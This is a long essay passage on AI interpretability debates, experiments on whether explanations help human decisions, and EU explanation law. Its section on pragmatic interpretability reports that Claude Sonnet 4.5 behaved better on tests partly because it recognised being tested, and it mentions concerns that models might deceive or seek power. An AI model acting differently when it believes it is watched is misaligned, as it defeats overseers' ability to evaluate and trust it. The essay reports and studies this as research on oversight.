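The argument against a short explanation of a whole model is strong, but an explanation of one answer can leave out everything that did not affect that answer. Such an explanation can be short only if each answer depends on a small part of the network. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a given size that best reproduces a model's output. A small part, mostly in the early layers, could reproduce the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, but reproducing the other probabilities took a larger part. This suggests that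 the main answer may be easier to explain than the unlikely alternatives, which gives some support to both sides. However, a part that is small compared with billions of weights may still be far too large for a person to read.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In 2023, for example, DeepMind researchers spent months identifying which parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, were involved in one task. Those parts did less well when the format of the task changed slightly, so the explanation was incomplete. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the field's returns have been "roughly nonexistent". This is too harsh, since the explanation of the addition network survived severe tests, but the best explanations do come from small networks or narrow tasks. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study and adjust patterns across many neurons. That approach also has to deal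 with the gap between reading a pattern and controlling what the network does.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued the opposite a month earlier. *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes his essay as calling people's lack of understanding of their own AI systems "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". According to *Dario Amodei — The Urgency of Interpretability*, a set of notes on the essay, his main reasons concerned safety. A model might seek power or deceive people, and developers who do not know why it acts as it does would have trouble noticing. This is a reason to want an explanation, but little evidence that one is possible. Amodei hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that a real MRI shows which regions of a brain are active but cannot trace a thought neuron by neuron.

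In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), the Stanford researcher Christopher Potts argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. He adds that biologists have not given up on understanding living things. Researchers do have much better access to a network than to a cell. But people designed the training procedure and not the resulting mechanism, as Hinton has said, so having built the network helps less than it seems.

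Potts also rejects the claim that the research has produced nothing useful. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a new way of analysing image networks to find a better classifier. Studies of how language models keep track of word order later helped developers build models that can read much longer texts. These examples show that partial understanding can improve a network. However, Potts counts any careful analysis of a network as interpretability, which makes his claim easier to support.

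Potts concedes that he has no success story on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to find or correct the problem. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, Potts would rely mainly on adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for the time when such tests begin to fail.

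### Useful results or full understanding

Since December 2025, researchers have disagreed openly about what to aim for. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Neel Nanda's team had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering. The team now chooses a concrete safety task, tries the simplest methods first and judges them by how well they perform on that task. Nanda had already told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes".

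Their main example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, partly because it had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts as a direction representing awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this direction from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, and the researchers had only a very incomplete understanding of the model.

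Nanda's team gives several reasons to doubt that full understanding is near. Autoencoders leave an error that shows no sign of disappearing. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate and hide what the first part did. Current models also carry out long, multi-step tasks with outside tools, which makes their algorithms much more complicated. The team does not rule out eventual success, but it wants ambitious research to produce results on practical tasks as well.

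A method can do well on a task for the wrong reason. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now", which would get an excellent score but miss any careful liar. A reader of the Alignment Forum copy objected that people usually can't predict what the most important discoveries will be good for, and that Newton and Darwin could not have done so. A more immediate limitation for someone who wants a decision explained is that subtracting a direction can change what a model does without revealing why it did it.

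Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the original goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He wants to understand networks fully, and argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is really going on. A reader of the LessWrong copy replied that no person could hold all the detail an AI system absorbs from the world. The reader also considered a weaker goal, that a person could answer any specific question about the system given enough time. Meeting this goal would be enough to explain individual decisions, and much of the compression argument doesn't apply to it.

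### Networks with few connections

Gao's main evidence comes from an experiment in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). He and his colleagues trained language models in which most weights had to be zero, instead of untangling an ordinary network after training. Each unit in these models has few connections, so a person has fewer possible influences to check.

For each of several simple tasks, researchers removed as much of a sparse model as they could while keeping it good at the task, then did the same with an ordinary, dense model that had a similar error in predicting text. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller on average in the sparse model. At that ratio, a task that needed 800 connections in the dense model would need about 50 in the sparse one, which a person could plausibly draw and study.

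The researchers then removed only the circuit from the network. Performance fell severely, so the network had no separate backup that could do the task. This is a stronger result than finding a circuit that works by itself, since a network can contain several of those. But circuits that reproduced the model's behaviour more exactly needed more connections.

Comparing models with similar error hides the drawbacks of sparsity. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes weight-sparse models as retaining only some of their language ability, and Nanda's team sees no sign that inherently interpretable models will become cheap enough to compete with the most advanced ones. Rudin's proposal to build interpretable models from the start faces the same difficulty with language.

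Gao and colleagues tried to get around this by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps called bridges that convert the activations of each into those of the other. If the bridges work well enough, researchers could study a mechanism in the sparse model and test it in the dense one. However, the sparse model may do the task differently, as two networks with the same behaviour often do.

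In 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models had understandable roles on their own, far more than in dense models. This supports Gao's approach, but a network can still be hard to understand when each weight makes sense, as with a linear model that has 5,000 inputs.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) reported that its researchers still found sparse autoencoders useful for investigating worrying behaviour, but that even a short conversation could produce thousands of active features, many of them about grammar or particular words. They tried averaging the activations over a whole message before training the autoencoder. When a model wrongly answered that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9, the ordinary features were mostly about numbers, while the strongest feature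 from the averaged activations was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

Another language model chose the averaged features as the better description of a message 77% of the time. But it identified the right message out of ten only 74% of the time using the averaged features, compared with 95% using ordinary features. The averaged features are easier to use because they omit detail, which is the compromise Hendrycks and Hiscott predict. They may still be good enough for deciding which conversations to investigate.

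### Measurements that would show progress

Researchers could measure coverage better by choosing prompts at random and fixing the standard for success in advance. They could then report how often they met that standard, and how much of each answer depended on features they could name and how much on uninterpreted corrections. If the success rate rose from a quarter to a half under those conditions, it would show much more progress than another collection of good examples.

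To answer the objection about unusual cases, researchers would have to write down their explanation before using it to predict how the model will respond to rare inputs and altered activations. If the explanation predicted typical answers but failed in these cases, that would confirm the sceptics' suspicion. Features should also have to score higher than those from a random network, on a measure that rewards more than recognising single words.

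Tools tested on practical tasks should be compared with a fair baseline, such as a linear probe or an investigator who can only question the model. Finding a hidden goal that researchers have planted in a model is a good task because the researchers know the right answer and the investigators do not. In one such test, natural language autoencoders did much better than other tools, but most attempts still failed.

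The important questions for sparse networks are how much extra computing they need to match a dense model, and whether their circuits stay small as the models grow and the tasks get harder. The bridges between sparse and dense models need a separate test. Researchers could use a sparse model to predict how changes to its dense partner will affect the dense model's answers, then make the changes and count how many predictions were right.

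## Whether explanations improve people's decisions and meet legal duties

Whether an explanation improves people's decisions is a separate question from whether it is faithful to the network, and answering it requires experiments on people. A radiologist who spends ten seconds on each X-ray has no time to study a circuit, however accurate it is, but a heat map might draw her attention to a tumour even if it misdescribes the network.

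These experiments usually measure how often people are right with the AI's help. That depends on how they treat good and bad advice:

accuracy = p × (share right when the AI is right) + (1 − p) × (share right when the AI is wrong)

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and an explanation makes people trust it more. When the AI is right, the share of people's decisions that are correct rises from 80% to 90%. When the AI is wrong, that share falls from 60% to 20%. Overall accuracy rises from 78% to 83%, although people now miss twice as many of the AI's errors. An explanation can therefore improve average accuracy while making people worse at catching the errors it is supposed to expose.

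### Heat maps in a factory and a hospital

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. They asked 48 workers at a Siemens factory to find defects in 200 pictures of circuit boards, and 113 American radiologists to find lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw an AI system's score from 0 to 100, and half of each group, chosen at random, also saw a heat map of the image regions behind the score.

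The table below reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of defects or lesions that people caught and the share of defect-free boards or healthy patients that they cleared.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions caught | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
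| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The workers improved on every measure, and most of those with heat maps did better than the AI alone. The radiologists gained 4.7 percentage points but caught no more lesions. They gained because they correctly judged more of the healthy patients to be healthy, about 77% instead of 68% (inferred from the other figures in the table). They also overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes, though that difference may be due to chance.

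*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites this study as evidence that explanations help experts overrule an AI when it is wrong, but only the results for factory workers support that. For the radiologists, the heat maps mostly reduced unnecessary disagreement with a system that was usually right.

A smaller trial found almost no benefit from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes how 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, then with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map added, but the second increase was not statistically significant. The trial was one of only eight studies that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

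### A biased model with truthful heat maps

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a harder test in JAMA in December 2023. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose the causes of patients' respiratory failure, which could be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Clinicians saw an AI's rating of each patient, and half of them, chosen at random, also saw heat maps. PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) adds that the clinicians worked in 13 states and that three cases in each series came with systematically biased advice.

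Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model improved this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 with them. The researchers also built models with deliberate faults, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The faulty models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps. With heat maps, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

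The heat maps accurately reflected the fault, highlighting low bone density when the model was responding to age and body fat when it was responding to weight. But a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was irrelevant to the lungs, work out what the model was doing and then discount its advice. Most of the harm remained, so an accurate explanation is not enough to protect a busy user from a bad model.

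This seems to conflict with the husky experiment, in which LIME helped most of the students notice that a classifier relied on snow. But those students had studied machine learning and their task was to judge the classifier, while Jabbour's clinicians were judging patients. Heat maps might be useful to an auditor who looks at a hundred of them before a hospital buys the system, but nearly useless to a doctor who sees one beside a patient's X-ray.

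### Explanations without content

If people respond more to the presence of an explanation than to its content, their trust is poor evidence that the explanation is good. In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, someone asked to go first at a library photocopier. For small requests, 60% of people agreed when given no reason, 94% when told the person was in a rush, and 93% when told only that the person had to make copies.

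In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) looked for the same effect with an app that recommended meals. They divided 30 people into three groups of ten. One group got no explanations. Another got empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed the user's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third group read how the app used age, weight and height to calculate calories and nutrients, and was told the app's level of certainty.

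Two people in the group without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who got empty explanations and all ten who got full ones. Participants were choosing meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. When the app recommended salad for lunch, four people in each group that got explanations chose it, but nobody in the group without explanations did.

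Eiband and colleagues used groups of ten, which are too small to show that empty and full explanations work equally well, and they did not test a high-risk decision. The app also had no algorithm behind it. The researchers had written its recommendations in advance, so even the "real" explanations were false, though more informative. The experiment shows that people may trust a detailed explanation of a calculation that never took place.

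Other experiments show limits to this result. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and found that fewer of those who received bogus explanations followed the AI. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. So people do not accept every explanation, but they judge explanations by how plausible they seem, and a dishonest designer can aim for plausibility. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) modelled how people respond to explanations and altered the explanations to push decisions in a chosen direction. The altered explanations influenced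 people, who often noticed nothing wrong.

### Predicting the model and deciding well

Some studies measure understanding instead of trust. In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) asked 782 people to predict whether defendants would reoffend and 561 people to predict whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area. Each person made 32 predictions and could revise them after seeing a model's answers. Some people also saw one of four kinds of explanation, including feature contributions and counterfactuals. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* reports that explanations made people better at predicting how the model's output would change with its input.

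That is evidence of the functional understanding that the philosophers defend. But Wang and Yin found that the effects differed greatly between the two subjects, and people generally knew more about reoffending than about forests. Understanding a model may also do little to improve decisions. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared the kind of artificial task researchers often use, such as guessing an AI's answer, with real decisions made with its help. Neither results on the artificial tasks nor people's own ratings of the system predicted results on the decisions.

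### Explanations written by language models

Unlike a heat map, which can only highlight parts of an input, a language model can argue for an answer. The strongest evidence that such arguments help comes from an experiment in which people answered questions from the American law school admission test with advice from an AI that was right 60% of the time. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that they scored 48.5% when they saw only the AI's answer, 47.0% when they also saw its probabilities, and 55.5% with explanations from experts. With explanations from a language model, they scored 72.5%, which was also higher than the AI's own 60%.

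*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also distinguishes correct advice from incorrect advice. People shown the model's explanations agreed with 89.2% of its correct answers, compared with 62.5% when they saw only the answer. The formula at the start of this section implies that they found the right answer in about 47% of the cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 27.5% without explanations. Both shares rose, as they did for the factory workers, but people with explanations still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

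Other experiments were less encouraging. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on the AI but did not make them more accurate on average, because people became worse at judging when to follow it. Persuasive explanations also slowed them down. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), reading a model's analysis helped on balance for every model tested, but people sometimes switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. This happened in 6.6% of cases with the worst model.

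Adding sources seems an obvious remedy, since readers can check them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with passages from guidelines, textbooks or case reports. The doctors judged whether each passage supported the model's answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

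The cases in which the doctor and the model disagreed, and one of them was right, show what the citations did:

| | A citation seemed to support the model | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, model right: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Doctor right, model wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

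The doctors had reason to trust supported answers. When most of the doctors who rated a question found a supporting citation, the model was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. But when a wrong answer seemed to have support, 15 of the 23 doctors who had answered correctly gave up their own answer. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign citations at random, so a doctor who already found an answer convincing may have been quicker to see support for it.

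A citation also differs from a heat map in that it gives a reason to believe the answer, whether or not the cited passage led the model to it. For a doctor treating a patient, that reason may be what matters. Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly propose that people treat a model's explanations as arguments to evaluate.

### Why the results differ

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations. Whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference.

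That finding comes from comparing experiments that differed in many other ways, and it predates most explanations by language models. We would also expect an average near zero if explanations helped in some settings and harmed in others. The results varied greatly, and Vaccaro and colleagues could account for only part of the variation.

The results depended most on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. The combination beat the person alone by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one set of experiments, people classified birds correctly 81% of the time and an AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves.

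Expertise cannot be the whole reason. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with people recruited online, those people gained 6.3 points from heat maps, almost as much as the workers. A better account is that explanations help when they make the answer easier to check. A heat map of a circuit board shows where a component may be missing, and anyone can look there to check. A question in a law-school test contains everything needed to judge an argument about it. Checking whether a grey patch on an X-ray is pneumonia takes training, and even a specialist may remain unsure. No explanation lets a judge check, when making a decision, whether a defendant will reoffend.

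This account fits most of the results, but the evidence for it comes from comparing different experiments, so it still needs a direct test. Researchers could give the same people the same predictions with explanations of equal length, only some of which make the answer easier to check.

Trusting a system too little can do as much harm as trusting it too much. Amann and colleagues describe a system in Copenhagen that analyses emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher to a likely cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognise about 75% of these cases, and the system alone recognises more of them, sooner. Yet in a randomised trial, dispatchers with the system did no better than those without it, because they rarely acted adequately on its alerts. The system raised many false alarms and did not show which words had triggered an alert. Showing the words might help a dispatcher decide what to ask next,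 but nobody knows whether it would have changed the trial's result.

Results can also differ because of how researchers set up the test. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the participants saw only correct advice, so anything that made them more likely to follow it would also have made them more accurate. Designers can try to limit this deference by making users commit to an answer before they see the AI's, or wait thirty seconds, which *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* recommends. Committing first is not enough on its own, since Chanda's doctors had all recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's.

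### What European law requires

These experiments tested people who make decisions, but the legal right to an explanation belongs to the person a decision affects. That person may be owed an explanation even if it would not make anyone's decisions more accurate. Rueda and colleagues argue on ethical grounds that a decision affecting someone's health must not be arbitrary, so that person is entitled to its justification.

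The General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions about them. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly serious effects and no person plays a meaningful part in making it. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk, and she asked how the assessment worked.

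The Court held that the company responsible must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula or algorithm nor a detailed description of every step meets the duty. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

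Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions where a person makes the final choice. It applies to high-risk systems on a list that includes those used for credit scoring, recruitment and access to education. If a decision based on such a system seriously affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The organisation that used the system, such as a bank, must give the explanation. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. AI in medical devices mostly falls under a different list, so Article 86 would seldom help a patient who wanted a diagnosis explained.

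Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to systems on the list that Article 86 relies on. It is less clear whether the delay also applies to the right itself. An applicant could argue that it does not, because Article 86 is in the Act's chapter on enforcement and remedies, not the chapter that sets duties for high-risk systems. A bank could reply that the right depends on the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, which do not apply yet. Until a court or the legislature settles the point, the privacy regulation is the safer basis for a request.

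### Which explanations could meet these duties

A readable model makes compliance easiest if it is small. A bank could show an applicant how many points she got for income and debts, and the total she needed. If the model had 4,000 terms, printing them all would fail for the same reason as printing an algorithm. Hinton objected to a duty to explain on the grounds that no simple set of rules could replace a large network, but the Court required only an account of how the applicant's own data affected her result.

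A counterfactual, such as "With €300 more income a month, you would have qualified", comes closest to the Court's suggestion. It is intelligible and easy to check, but it may be incomplete because it does not list the other data the bank used, and many other changes might also have reversed the decision.

Shapley values would give each item of data a share of the result, but they would not show the applicant whether a higher income would have helped. A circuit diagram might be the most faithful account available, but most applicants could not use it, so it is better suited to a regulator or an expert witness. None of these methods covers everything Article 86 requires, because the bank must also describe what its staff did with the model's output.

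The Court's ruling requires an explanation to describe the principles actually applied, so an unfaithful one should fail. If a model rejected an applicant because of her age and the bank blamed her income, the explanation would be false about what she is entitled to know. An empty explanation like those Eiband and colleagues used would also fail, even if the applicant trusted it.

However, the ruling does not seem to require an explanation to be faithful to each step inside a network. A bank could truthfully report which data mattered and how the result varied with them without knowing which neurons were involved. An explanation that is faithful only to the model's behaviour could therefore be lawful, although researchers in mechanistic interpretability would call it incomplete.

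Article 86 does not include the Court's wording about what was actually applied. It is hard to call a false explanation meaningful, but the article leaves more room for dispute, particularly when an employee makes the final decision. The employee may accept the model's recommendation and then sincerely give a reason that did not affect the decision, as people did in the experiments with swapped photographs.

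Enforcement is difficult in practice because a language model could write thousands of polite, specific rejection letters that all appeared to comply. To test the letters, a regulator would need access to the model that made the decisions. The regulator could then change only the income on each application, raising or lowering it to the figure the letter implied would be enough, and count how many rejections became approvals.
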